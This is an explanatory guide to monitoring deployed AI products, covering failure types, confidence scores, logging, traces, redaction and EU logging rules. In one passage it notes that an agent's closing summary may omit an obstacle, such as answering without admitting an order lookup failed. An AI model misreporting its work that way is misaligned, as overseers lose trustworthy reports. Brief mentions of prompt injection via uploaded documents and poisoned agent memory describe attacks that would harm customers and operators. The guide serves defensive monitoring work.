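# Detecting failures in deployed AI products: confidence scores, anomaly alerts, logs and user feedback

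## What detection controls are and which failures they must catch

A detection control reveals a failure while it is happening or afterwards. Auditors and security engineers distinguish it from preventive controls, which stop a failure from happening, and corrective controls, which repair the damage. The team running an AI product, such as a support chatbot or a coding assistant, uses detection controls to learn when the product is giving wrong answers, when it has got worse, or when someone is abusing it. Testing before release cannot catch every such failure, because the same question can produce different answers on different days and customers ask things that no tester thought of.

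An invented company has a customer-support assistant that answers 50,000 questions a day about orders, refunds and accounts. Of those answers, 1,000 (2%) are seriously wrong, meaning that a customer who acted on one would lose money or a lot of time. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a sale item, when the limit is 14. Prevention would have been a test before release, or a rule that makes the assistant copy return limits from the policy page. Detection is whatever alerts the team to the mistake, such as a low confidence score, a reviewer who happens to read the answer, or the customer's complaint. Correction means putting things right with her, fixing the source of the error and looking for other customers who got the same answer.

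Teams can't correct a failure until they detect it. Much of prevention also depends on detection, because teams write many of their tests from failures they have already found. Wu (2026) gives a small example in *When Errors Become Narratives*, which reviews 15 incidents in a personal-assistant system that Wu built and runs. The system's automated rule checks had prevented none of the incidents, but after they were updated with the lessons learned, they could block a repeat in 87% of cases.

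### Where failures arise

Besides the AI model, such a product includes the system prompt (standing instructions the company places before every conversation), a document search that fetches help pages for the model to read, tools (programs the model can call, for instance to look up an order), the servers that run all this, and the interface where the customer types. The wrong return limit could come from almost any of these parts. The model may have made it up, the system prompt may contain last year's rule, the document search may have fetched an old page, the order tool may have returned the wrong item, or the interface may have cut off the sentence with the exception for sale goods.

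Failures in AI products often start outside the model. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes 27.2% of Microsoft's high-severity incidents to infrastructure, 24.5% to configuration, 21.5% to code bugs, 14.1% to customers' own usage and 12.7% to operating errors. Some of these causes changed the text itself, as when faulty graphics chips produced gibberish. The data run from June 2020 to February 2024 and describe a cloud provider, so the shares would differ for a support assistant. More recently, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline of its coding tool Claude Code in March and April 2026 to a default setting, a caching bug and a line in the system prompt.

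### Four kinds of failure

An isolated wrong answer is a single bad response from a product that is otherwise working as usual. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline's policy did not allow, and a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, blames the model less than the lack of any component that checked its claims against the airline's actual policies before a customer saw them. A trade-press article, PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), describes a wider problem in which chatbots fill gaps with invented answers that resemble company policy, and courts, regulators and insurers leave the business to pay. Such an error can occur when nothing else about the product has changed, so comparing this week with last week will not find it, and a person or program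 has to examine the answer itself.

A regression is a loss of quality caused by a change to the model, the prompt, the software or the servers. It has a starting date, so comparing quality before and after is useful if the team knows that something changed and measures the right thing. Both conditions can be hard to meet. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about server and routing bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025, Anthropic admits that its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting.

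Drift is a change over time in what users send, or in how inputs relate to correct outputs. For example, a company launches a new product, and questions about it grow from a small share to a tenth of the traffic while the help pages barely cover it. Or the law on refunds changes, and a question that customers have asked for years now has a different right answer. Usage varies, and Bajaj applies "model drift" to cases where a provider updates its model without telling the companies that use it. Because a change made on a specific date caused that loss of quality, it is better to call it a regression, even if the company never learns the date.

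In misuse and attacks, someone tries to get something from the product that its owner does not want to give. They may coax the assistant into granting refunds, try to extract other customers' details, or hide instructions in an uploaded document. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds attacks on the budget, in which people send requests that use as much computation as possible. Each answer may be entirely correct, so grading answers for accuracy can miss the abuse. Unlike drift and software bugs, people who notice that they have been blocked will try another way.

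### Why the servers can look healthy

Most companies already monitor their servers, usually by tracking uptime (the share of time the service responds), latency (how long a response takes) and error codes (numbers a server uses to mark a request as failed or successful). A flood of abusive requests may well change these measures, but an isolated wrong answer, a regression or gradual drift often will not.

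One of Wu's incidents shows how. A logging bug saved a web error page in a cache that a language model used to write a digest for the system's owner. The model received error messages instead of news and turned them into an industry analysis of a fabricated "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a site that hosts AI models. The system sent this out as a routine digest, no detector fired, and every test kept passing. The saved page had contained an error code, but the finished message did not.

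The support assistant can also fail without producing an error. It can state the wrong return limit in two seconds, and the server marks the request with code 200, the web's code for success. After a bad edit to the system prompt, it may even respond faster because its answers are shorter. When a failure comes from drift in customers' questions, no software has changed. According to *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalog of failures in systems that serve language models, monitoring systems miss such failures because they count a request as successful if it returns code 200 within the time limit, whether or not the answer is right. The catalog contains only two silent failures, so this claim rests on how the systems work rather than on a count of failures.

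Some counts of silent failures exist, but each is biased. Bajaj classed 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a user's complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. Incidents tend to become public because they did harm, so the figure may not hold for failures in general. Wu reports that a person reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures in a set of 22 incidents, some of which had lasted 60 days. But Wu included only incidents with a silent phase, and they all come from one system with one operator.

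Chen and colleagues had access to a company's whole incident database, so their figures are the most useful of the three. In 14.5% of the high-severity incidents, the service returned invalid output without raising an error. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of all the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Part of that gap probably reflects how new the services were (45.9% were still in development or preview), and monitoring may have improved since early 2024. But the figures largely leave out isolated wrong answers, because a cloud provider does not open a high-severity ticket for one bad answer to one customer.

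### The signals

To detect these failures, a team therefore needs signals about the product's answers and how people use it. In *AI System Observability*, a control for banks and similar firms, the open-source financial-technology foundation FINOS advises them to record inputs, outputs, confidence scores, software versions and security events, establish what is normal, and raise alerts on large departures from it. FINOS gives no test results for this guidance. The table sets out the main signals.

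| Signal | What it observes | When it arrives | Failures it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | How likely one answer is to be correct, as a number | With the answer, often before the customer sees it | Isolated wrong answers |
| Graded sample | Whether selected live answers are right, in the judgment of a person or a judge model (a language model that grades answers) | Minutes to days later | Regressions and drift |
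| Anomaly alert | A departure from the normal range in traffic, cost, answer length or another metric | Minutes to days later, once enough requests have come in | Sudden regressions, floods of abuse |
| Log | What happened in a request: time, versions, searches, tool calls, sometimes the text | At once, but useful only when someone searches it | Misuse patterns, and the cause of any failure |
| User feedback | Ratings, complaints, repeated questions, requests for a human | Seconds to weeks later, or never | Errors that the customer can recognize |

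No row of the table can stand in for the rest. Bajaj cites a 2026 study by Pandey of systems in which AI models act as agents, where no standard metric detected more than two of seven kinds of failure. In one of Pandey's cases accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. (Pandey also labeled incidents for Bajaj's study, so the two works are not fully independent.)

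Each signal can also be present but useless. A confidence score helps only if it is at least roughly calibrated, so that answers with a score of 80% are right about 80% of the time. A log helps only if someone reads it. In another of Wu's incidents, a component fell back to an unfiltered mode and logged the change, but nobody read the entry for five days.

### Measuring a detector

To judge a detector, a team first needs ground truth, the verified answer that determines whether an output is right or wrong. For a question about return limits, ground truth is the policy in force that day. For "where is my parcel?", it is the carrier's record at that minute. For "which plan would suit me?", there may be no answer that two reviewers would agree on.

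The base rate is the share of all cases in which the failure is present, here 2%. The detection rate is the share of real failures that a detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it flags. Suppose the company installs a program with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. On an ordinary day it flags 800 of the 1,000 wrong answers. It also flags 5% of the 49,000 sound ones, which is 2,450. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, and it comes to 800 out of 3,250, or about 25%. Three out of four answers that land on a reviewer's desk have nothing seriously wrong with them. In general:

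precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

When failures are this rare, precision depends more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate. If the program caught all 1,000 wrong answers but still flagged 5% of the sound ones, precision would rise only to 29%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1%, with detection still at 80%, would raise precision to 62%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that never flags anything classifies 98% of the answers correctly.

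Published figures need care because papers use these terms differently. Chen and colleagues use "false alarm rate" for the share of monitor-raised incidents that turned out to be false, which was 11.0% for generative-AI services and 3.8% for other services. In the terms above, the monitors on generative-AI services had a precision of 89%. Neither rate measures how often the monitors fire when nothing is wrong.

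### What practitioners told NIST

Ground truth is hard to get in live use, and so are baselines, the records of normal performance needed to tell whether a number is abnormal. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), also known as NIST AI 800-4, is the fullest account of these shortages. The team wrote it for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one for 157 participants through NIST's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the document also gives a total of over 250. The team also reviewed 87 papers, none later than June 2025, and grouped the findings from the papers and workshops by theme.

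Six categories of monitoring came out of this:

- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- Operational: is service consistent across the infrastructure?
- Human factors: is the system transparent to people, and is its output of high quality?
- Security: is it safe from attacks and misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and directives?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote "human flourishing"?

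Regressions and drift belong mainly under functionality, and misuse under security. Uptime and latency are operational matters. A wrong answer to a single customer could go under functionality or human factors. Rao and colleagues accept that their categories overlap.

They mainly found gaps in monitoring practice. Participants and papers alike described a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. On functionality, people asked whether anyone had established performance baselines and how large a deviation should trigger action. They also lacked good ground-truth datasets. Rao and colleagues quote a paper by Dolin and others, which explains that verified labels are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment. The support company would have this problem immediately.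 We know its 2% figure only because the example is invented. A real team would have to estimate the figure by checking answers by hand, and without an estimate from last month it could not tell whether 2% was normal or a sign of trouble.

The document is good evidence that practitioners feel these gaps, but weaker evidence of how large the gaps are, because it collects opinions, largely from anonymous participants, and tests no monitoring method. Rao and colleagues also mention a possibility raised in the literature, that some of the missing methods already exist in research that describes the problem in other terms.

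## Choosing what to log for each request

A team has to decide what to log before anything goes wrong, because it can't record a request afterward. Asking the assistant the same question again is a poor substitute, because the model may answer differently and someone may have since edited the help page or the system prompt. For this reason, OWASP's *Input threats*, part of an AI security guide from a nonprofit that publishes security standards, recommends linking each output to its input and to the conditions that produced it, such as the model version and settings.

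### One complete record

The table contains the full record for the answer that told a customer they had 60 days to return a sale item when the limit was 14. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text changes.

| Field | Value | Question it helps to answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Time | November 12, 2026, 14:03:07 UTC; took 2.1 seconds | Did the failure start before or after a given change? |
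| Request ID | r-81f2 | Which steps and which complaint belong to this answer? |
| User and session | u-4c19; s-7730, third question | Did the same person have to ask again? |
| Model requested, model that answered | support-large; support-large-2026-10-28 | Did the provider switch models? |
| System prompt version | 41 | Did an edit to the instructions cause this? |
| Settings | Temperature (randomness) 0.2; at most 400 output tokens | Did someone change how the model runs? |
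| Server and route | EU region, group 2, machine 17 | Do failures cluster on certain machines? |
| Retrieved documents | returns-policy, hash 9be1; delivery-faq, hash 77c0 | What did the model have to work from? |
| Tool calls | Order lookup, no error: one jacket, on sale, delivered November 9 | Did the tool return the right facts? |
| Tokens and finish reason | 4,310 in, 96 out; "stop" | What did the answer cost, and is it complete? |
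| Filter decisions | Input passed; output passed | Did a safety filter block, alter or miss anything? |
| Confidence score | 0.93, scorer version 6 | Why did the answer go out without a check? |
| Text of question and answer | In a separate store, key 7f3a | What did the customer ask and read? |
| Reason for keeping the text | 1% random sample | Can this record count toward an overall failure rate? |
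| Feedback | Complaint on November 27, ticket 5519 | Did anyone notice? |

In this record from November 12, the only clue to the failure is the hash of the returns policy. The answer passed the filters, the confidence score was high and the tool worked. But the hash, 9be1, belongs to a version of the policy that the company replaced in October. The document search was still serving the old copy, and the model repeated it accurately. Without the hash, an engineer investigating the complaint would open the current policy, find the correct limit of 14 days, and be inclined to blame the model.

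OWASP recommends logging the ID and hash of every passage in the model's input, so that an investigator can tell whether an answer was invented or came from a document. It prefers hashes because logging the full text could leak confidential material. This works only if the company keeps old versions of its pages to compare against. If it does, an investigator can also search the logs for the hash of an outdated passage and find other customers whose answers drew on it, without reading anyone's messages.

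The user field contains a pseudonym, a code that stands in for the customer's name. The session code links the questions a customer asks in one session. Without it, a customer who phrases the same question three ways looks like three different customers.

The record has two model names because companies often request a model by a general name and the provider decides which version answers. Logging the name of the version that answered is the easiest way to detect the unannounced model updates that Bajaj complains about, provided that the provider changes the name when it changes the model. The record also includes the server to help detect faults like the routing bugs in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, since the average over fifty machines will barely change if only one is faulty.

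"Stop" means the model ended the answer itself. "Length" would mean it reached the 400-token limit, perhaps just before the sentence about sale goods. The team should log confidence and filter scores as well as the resulting decisions. If it later considers a stricter threshold, it can then count how many past answers that threshold would have held back.

Feedback usually arrives after the rest of the record is complete, in this case 15 days later. The complaint form must therefore include the request ID, or staff will have to match the complaint to an answer by hand.

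A team also needs a log of changes to the product. OWASP suggests recording each release or rollback of a model, each prompt update and each change to a safeguard. Without the dates of these changes, a team that sees quality fall on a particular day has to ask around to find out what changed.

### Linking the steps of a request

The table combines several steps into one record. To answer the question, the assistant's software ran an input filter, called the model (which output a request for the order details), looked up the order, searched the help pages, called the model again to write the answer, and ran an output filter. A trace records each step in a separate entry, called a span. Each span contains the trace's ID, its own ID, the ID of the step that started it, and its start and end times. With this information, a monitoring program can draw the request as a tree and show, for example,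 that the help-page search ran after the order lookup and took 0.2 seconds.

One flat record per request may be enough for a chatbot with a fixed sequence of steps, but not for an agent, a system in which the model chooses which tools to use and in what order. Suppose the company lets the assistant issue refunds. It checks an order, reads an uploaded receipt, has a second agent verify the amount and pays out $400. If the payment was wrong, the team needs to know whether the amount came from the order system, the receipt or the second agent. OWASP's list for tool calls includes the tool's name, its arguments (or a hash of them), the identity that made the call, whether a human approved it, and an ID that connects the calls of different agents. It also includes each call's position in the sequence, because some attacks consist of steps that look harmless on their own, such as reading an outside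 document and then immediately taking a sensitive action.

Agents that keep notes between conversations also need a log of changes to those notes. A false note saved on Monday can lead to a bad answer on Friday, and Friday's trace will not show where the note came from. OWASP therefore recommends logging every write to an agent's memory with its source, author, time and hash.

Traces break easily. Each program has to pass the trace ID to the next, and if the order system drops it, the lookup appears in the log as an event with no parent. Some steps may never be logged. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* encourages developers to add their own logging for tool calls that automatic logging doesn't cover, since application code often runs tools directly. A gap in a trace can therefore mean that the agent skipped the step or that nobody logged it.

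### What OpenTelemetry standardizes

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names and meanings of fields, so that one vendor's software can interpret logs from another's. For example, `gen_ai.request.model` records the model requested, and `gen_ai.response.model` records the model that answered. The conventions define spans for model calls, document retrieval and tool use. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating and running an agent, with fields for the agent's version and the conversation.

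Very little of this is compulsory. For a model call, OpenTelemetry always requires only the type of operation and the provider. It recommends the token counts, the finish reason and the model that answered. The following are opt-in, meaning that software leaves them out unless the company switches them on:

- the messages and the answer
- the system prompt
- the retrieved documents
- the arguments and results of tool calls

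With the default settings, the company would not have recorded the outdated returns policy or the result of the order lookup. Even if it turned on logging for retrieved documents, the format specifies only an ID and a relevance score for each, so the company would have to add the hash itself. The list for model calls also has no field for the system prompt's version. The company could add one, or raise the agent's version number whenever anyone edits the prompt.

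OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions are still changing. According to the database vendor Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added a way to record evaluation results, version 1.40 added the retrieval span and version 1.41 added reasoning tokens. OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for the conventions in May. Wang (2026), writing for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the conventions moved there in June and that on August 21 they still had "Development" status and no official release.

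Renaming a logged field can break an alert that depends on it. Version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry conventions replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. After an upgrade, an alert that counts errors by the old name would find none, which could be mistaken for an absence of errors. Two parts of one product can also use different names, because OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing logging software not to switch versions unless the user asks. A team should probably still adopt the conventions, since the alternative is to invent its own names. It should store the version of the conventions with each record and check its alerts after every upgrade.

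### How much text to keep

The most contested choice is whether to keep what customers wrote and what the assistant replied. Customers type addresses, card numbers and medical details into support chats, and this is a larger difficulty than storage cost, which is rarely an obstacle for a product like this one. At about four characters per token, the full text of 50,000 requests the size of the one above comes to a little under a gigabyte a day, though agents that read long documents can produce far more.

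A company can log only metadata, or it can log the full text of every request, of a random sample, or of flagged requests only. The next table applies these four policies to the support assistant, using the detector from the earlier example, which flags 80% of seriously wrong answers and 5% of sound ones.

| Policy | Texts stored per day | Seriously wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0 | 0 |
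| Full text, every request | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Full text, random 1% | 500 | about 10 |
| Full text, flagged requests only | 3,250 | 800 |
| Full text, flagged requests plus a random 1% of the rest | about 3,720 | about 802 |

Metadata can show a surge in traffic, a jump in cost, shorter answers or a tool that keeps failing. It won't show that a fluent, normal-length answer contains the wrong number. The draft rules discussed below include a hash of the customer's input in the metadata, but a hash only identifies exact repeats, so it wouldn't match "Can I return this?" with "Can I send this back?"

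A random sample can contain any kind of failure, including kinds nobody has thought of, but it can easily miss rare ones. If 20 customers a day ask about sale returns and get the wrong limit, a 1% sample will contain one of those answers every five days on average, and there is a 24% chance that a whole week passes without one. When a customer complains, the chance that the company has the text of her request is 1 in 100. It's better to sample whole conversations than single requests, because the input to a request usually includes the customer's earlier messages but never her next one, in which she may object to the answer.

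If the company keeps only flagged requests, it stores 6.5% of the text and captures 80% of the serious errors, but it has no text for the other 200 wrong answers a day. Every wrong answer in the log is one that the detector caught, so the team might conclude from its own records that the detector misses nothing. If the flags come only from security filters, nearly all of the 1,000 errors would be missing from the log, because those filters don't flag a polite and confident answer about return limits.

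The option in the last row fixes most of this by adding a random 1% of the unflagged answers, which is only about 470 texts a day. About two of those are errors that the detector missed, or roughly 60 a month, which is enough for a rough estimate of how much it misses. The team then needs to record why it kept each text, because about 22% of the answers in the combined store are seriously wrong, and treating the store as a fair sample would give a failure rate 11 times too high.

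If the software decides at the start of a request whether to keep it, the decision can depend on the model and the server but not on the answer. To keep flagged answers, the system has to hold all the text until the checks have finished. It would have to hold the text for weeks to have it ready for complaints, but that is a retention question and belongs under storage.

### What standards and vendors prescribe

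Published rules on what to log conflict with each other. Version 1.0 of OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) contains 191 requirements that an auditor can test. They are grouped into 12 chapters, and the twelfth covers monitoring, logging and anomaly detection. Each requirement has a level from 1 to 3. Level 1 applies to every AI application, level 2 to customer-facing systems and those that process personal data, and level 3 to critical infrastructure and similar cases. The support company should meet levels 1 and 2.

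*Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*, a March 2026 draft of this chapter, required level 1 logs to contain security-relevant metadata without the content of prompts or responses by default. Its examples of metadata included the time, user, session, model version, system prompt version, token count, confidence score and filter outcome. Level 2 allowed full text only after a security-relevant event, such as a filter trigger or an anomaly flag, or where explicit user consent and a documented legal basis required it.

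That restriction may not be in version 1.0. The draft had eight requirements on logging requests and responses. In June 2026 Rico Komenda (2026), one of the project's leaders, moved 12 logging requirements from other chapters into chapter 12. Three of them became numbers seven to nine in the part on requests and responses, which suggests that at least two of the original eight had been removed or merged with others by then. A company preparing for an audit should take the rule on full text from the released chapter, not from the draft copies still online.

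The three additions cover input screening results, the exact identifier of a provider-hosted model, and document retrieval. Komenda also moved in a requirement for audit records of agents, including their identity, permissions, parameters and outcomes. All of these would help with quality problems as well as attacks.

The draft's rule on full text, by contrast, makes sense for security and privacy but would make quality problems harder to investigate. The wrong return limit triggered no filter or anomaly flag, so without the customer's consent and a legal basis for keeping the text, the company would have had no text to check when the complaint came in. A draft requirement from HITRUST, an organization that certifies information security, mainly in health care, calls instead for logging the exact input and output, with the time, user, origin and model version. No company could follow both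 drafts as written for ordinary requests.

Software defaults conflict in the same way. OpenTelemetry tells software makers to leave text out by default, and for live products with heavy traffic or sensitive data it recommends storing text separately, with a reference in the trace. *LLM logging*, from the software company GitLab, bars the company's developers from logging user inputs or complete prompts without explicit permission. By contrast, Cloudflare's AI Gateway, a service that sits between a company's software and its model providers, stores prompts and responses unless the customer turns this off, according to Cloudflare's *Logging*. Since March 2026, customers have been able to keep only the metadata, according to Cloudflare's *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads* (2026), but this option doesn't change what a separate export service sends elsewhere. A company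 that uses several such products and accepts every default could easily have full text in one place and none in another.

### When a complete record misleads

Even a complete log can give a false picture of what the model did. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, but this may not show how they reached the answer. OWASP warns that the reasoning "is model output, not guaranteed internal computation." It is still worth logging when available, because a mismatch between the stated plan and the actual tool calls can be a sign of trouble. The provider may withhold the reasoning or return only a summary, so the company may see a count of reasoning tokens but not their content. After an incident, OWASP advises investigators to reconstruct the inputs, outputs and actions, not the model's hidden intent.

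An agent's closing summary has a similar weakness, because the model writes that too and may leave out an obstacle it ran into. For example, if an order lookup times out, the support assistant could answer from the general policy without mentioning that it hadn't seen the order.

The program that runs the tool should therefore log the result directly, whatever the model later writes about it. An error code isn't enough, because a lookup can succeed and still return an empty list or the record for the wrong customer's jacket. Logging what the model received would also have preserved the error page behind Wu's fabricated platform crisis.

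The logged answer may differ from what the customer read. A filter may have removed a sentence from the model's answer, or the chat window may have hidden the last line. Logging software can also shorten long messages, and OpenTelemetry notes that some monitoring systems can't accept texts as large as those that models handle. The company should log both the answer the model produced and the answer as it appeared on the customer's screen, and mark any text that its software has shortened.

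## Storing prompts and responses safely and lawfully

The full text of conversations is often the most useful part of a log, but it is also the most dangerous to keep. Customers give a support assistant more sensitive information than their requests require. Someone asking about a late parcel might explain that it contains a glucose monitor and that she has just left the hospital. Others paste in a password, a bank statement or, with a general-purpose assistant, a client's whole file. Because the log links each message to a session and a user code, anyone who copies it gets these details grouped by person.

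### How stored conversations have leaked

In January 2026 a security researcher who goes by Harry found that Chat & Ask AI, a popular phone app, had left its users' conversations open to outsiders. Some users had asked for help writing suicide notes, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. Harry reported access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users (Malwarebytes, *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages*, 2026). The cause was a wrong setting in Firebase, a Google service that stores data for apps. The app's maker, Codeway, reportedly fixed the error within hours of hearing about it on January 20, but the database may have been open for a long time before that, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. Harry then scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the same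 flaw in 103.

Chat & Ask AI passes questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Malwarebytes. But the leak came from the app's own database, so no privacy promise from a model provider would have prevented it. The company with the support assistant is in the same position, since it sends questions to someone else's model and keeps its own log.

In 2025, an unprotected server at Vyro AI, another app maker, exposed only several days' worth of logs, according to Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*. But the logs contained access tokens, the codes that keep a user signed in, which an attacker could have used to take over accounts and read older chats. Logging software should therefore discard tokens and passwords.

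Search engines can make such exposures worse. They had indexed Vyro's database months before the leak became public. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reports that search engines also indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, some of them about medical and psychological problems. Nobody had to attack a model in any of these cases. A team can check for this kind of fault with little effort by trying to read its own log store from outside the company without signing in.

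### Redacting text before it reaches the log

Software should redact, or remove, sensitive details before it writes the log, because copies soon spread to backups, dashboards and reviewers' spreadsheets. The usual tools are pattern rules, which recognize text in a fixed format such as card numbers and email addresses, and language models trained to spot names and places.

Suppose a customer writes, "It's Dana from the pharmacy in Lerwick. Card 4242 4242 4242 4242 got charged twice, my login is still Biscuit99, and I need the monitor before my scan on Friday." A redaction tool's pattern rule removes the card number, and a model probably removes "Dana" and "Lerwick." The tool may well miss the password because it looks like an ordinary word followed by a number. It will also leave in the medical scan, which isn't an identifier but is the detail Dana would least like a stranger to read. Redaction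 tools also tend to miss numbers spelled out or split between two messages, text inside photographs, and text in languages they handle poorly.

Redaction tools can also remove too much. Many treat "60 days" as a date, so a tool that deletes dates would blank out the assistant's wrong return limit, and the reviewer couldn't see the error. Redaction works better when it is limited to details that reviewers don't need and replaces each with a label such as "card number 1," so that a reviewer can still see whether the assistant repeated the right number.

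If a reviewer reads 500 redacted texts and finds nothing sensitive, up to 0.6% of all redacted texts could still contain sensitive information (at 95% confidence). At 50,000 conversations a day, that is up to 300 a day. The team should therefore treat redacted text as sensitive and protect it in the other ways described below.

For some requests, it is best to store no text. Cloudflare's metadata-only option can be set for each request, so a company could use it only for questions sent from, say, its medical products page.

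### Encryption, access and deletion

Encryption makes stored data unreadable without the key, which protects it if a disk is stolen or a backup is lost. It would probably not have helped Chat & Ask AI's users, because a database normally decrypts its contents for anyone its access rules let in, and the access rules were the problem. Encryption is more useful if the company keeps the keys in a separate system and uses a different key for each month or each customer. Destroying a key then makes every copy of the data encrypted with it unreadable, including copies in old backups.

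Most engineers who run the assistant need metadata every day but customers' text only occasionally. The company can give them the metadata by default and require a reason, such as a complaint number, before letting them open a conversation. It should also log who reads what and ask for an explanation when access is unusual, for example when a reviewer who normally opens ten conversations a day downloads 5,000 on a Sunday night. The people whose access is logged shouldn't be able to edit the log.

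Text and metadata should have different retention periods, because text does more harm if it leaks and loses its usefulness sooner. The support company might choose these:

| Data | Kept for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted text of all conversations | 30 days | Most complaints arrive by then |
| Random 1% sample of the text | 6 months | To compare quality over time |
| Text linked to a complaint | Until the dispute ends | Both sides may need to know what the assistant wrote |
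| Metadata | 13 months | To compare a month with the same month last year |
| Record of who read the text | 2 years | To investigate misuse by staff |

Deletion needs testing like any other function. One test is to search for the ID of a 40-day-old conversation that should have been deleted, checking the log, the backups, the monitoring vendor's system and the folder where reviewers save interesting examples. Any remaining copy is most likely to be in the reviewers' folder.

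### Showing that nobody altered the log

After an expensive mistake, someone may want to change the record. A hash chain makes such changes visible. Each entry includes a hash calculated from its own contents and from the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If someone edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. But an administrator who controls the whole log could edit the entry and recalculate the rest of the chain, so the company should send the latest hash every hour or so to a system that this administrator can't change. Even then, the chain can't reveal an event that the software never logged.

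Write-once storage instead blocks all edits and deletions until a set date. Both methods can conflict with the duty to delete. If the conversation itself is part of the chained entry, deleting it breaks the chain, and write-once storage prevents the company from deleting it before the set date. The usual solution is to put only metadata and a hash of the text in the protected log, and to keep the text in a separate store where it can be deleted.

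### Why hashing a prompt protects little

Storing a hash instead of the text can still expose the text. A hash can't be reversed directly, but the same text always gives the same hash, so anyone can hash a list of guesses and look for a match. An ordinary gaming graphics card can test billions of guesses a second.

An attacker can recover a card number from its stored hash by testing guesses. The first six digits identify the bank, and receipts often show the last four. The other six digits have a million possible combinations, which the check-digit rule for card numbers cuts to 100,000. A graphics card would find the right one almost instantly. A whole question can be just as easy to recover from its hash. If the company uses eight-digit order numbers, "How do I return order 48213977?" is one of only 100 million versions of the same sentence.

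Adding random characters, known as a salt, to each text before hashing prevents an attacker from testing one list of guesses against every record at once. But software usually stores the salt next to the hash, so an attacker who steals both can still test guesses against one record at a time. A keyed hash is stronger because nobody can test a guess without a secret key, which the company keeps elsewhere. Anyone with the key can still test guesses, so the company should treat even these hashes as personal data.

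The help page hashed in the record of the wrong return limit contains nothing secret, so it doesn't matter if someone guesses the text behind the hash.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has specific rules on logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These are mainly systems for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as screening or ranking job applicants, and AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. An assistant that answers questions about orders and refunds is almost certainly not high-risk.

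*Article 12*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, says a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. These records must help people identify risks, monitor how the system operates and follow its performance after sale. For most systems, the article doesn't list the fields to log or mention the full text of inputs. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

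Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must keep these logs for at least six months if they control them. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system. The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires providers to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life.

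The dates changed in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk rules because the technical standards for them were late. They now stand as follows:

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers | Build in automatic logging | December 2, 2027 (Annex III); August 2, 2028 (Annex I) |
| 19 | Providers | Keep logs for at least six months | Same dates |
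| 26(6) | Deployers | Keep logs for at least six months | Same dates |
| 72 | Providers | Monitor performance after sale | August 2, 2026 |

Some guides are out of date. The page for Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, for example, gives August 2, 2026 as its starting date.

Article 72 is in a different chapter from the others, and the postponement doesn't cover it, so the Act's general starting date applies. The article probably has little practical effect yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan that Article 72 requires.

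### Data-protection limits

Data-protection law overrides the six-month minimum in Articles 19 and 26, so the minimum does not give companies permission to keep every conversation that long. The amended Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, almost entirely intact. The GDPR already applies to the support company if it serves customers in the EU. Under it, the company needs a legal basis for collecting personal data, can keep the data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires, and must erase it on request, with some exceptions. A pseudonymous user code is still personal data if the company can link it back to a customer.

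The operator of a high-risk system could probably meet most of its logging duty by keeping metadata for six months and text for a shorter period, since Article 12 requires logs of events rather than conversations. No court has tested this reading yet because the duty hasn't taken effect.

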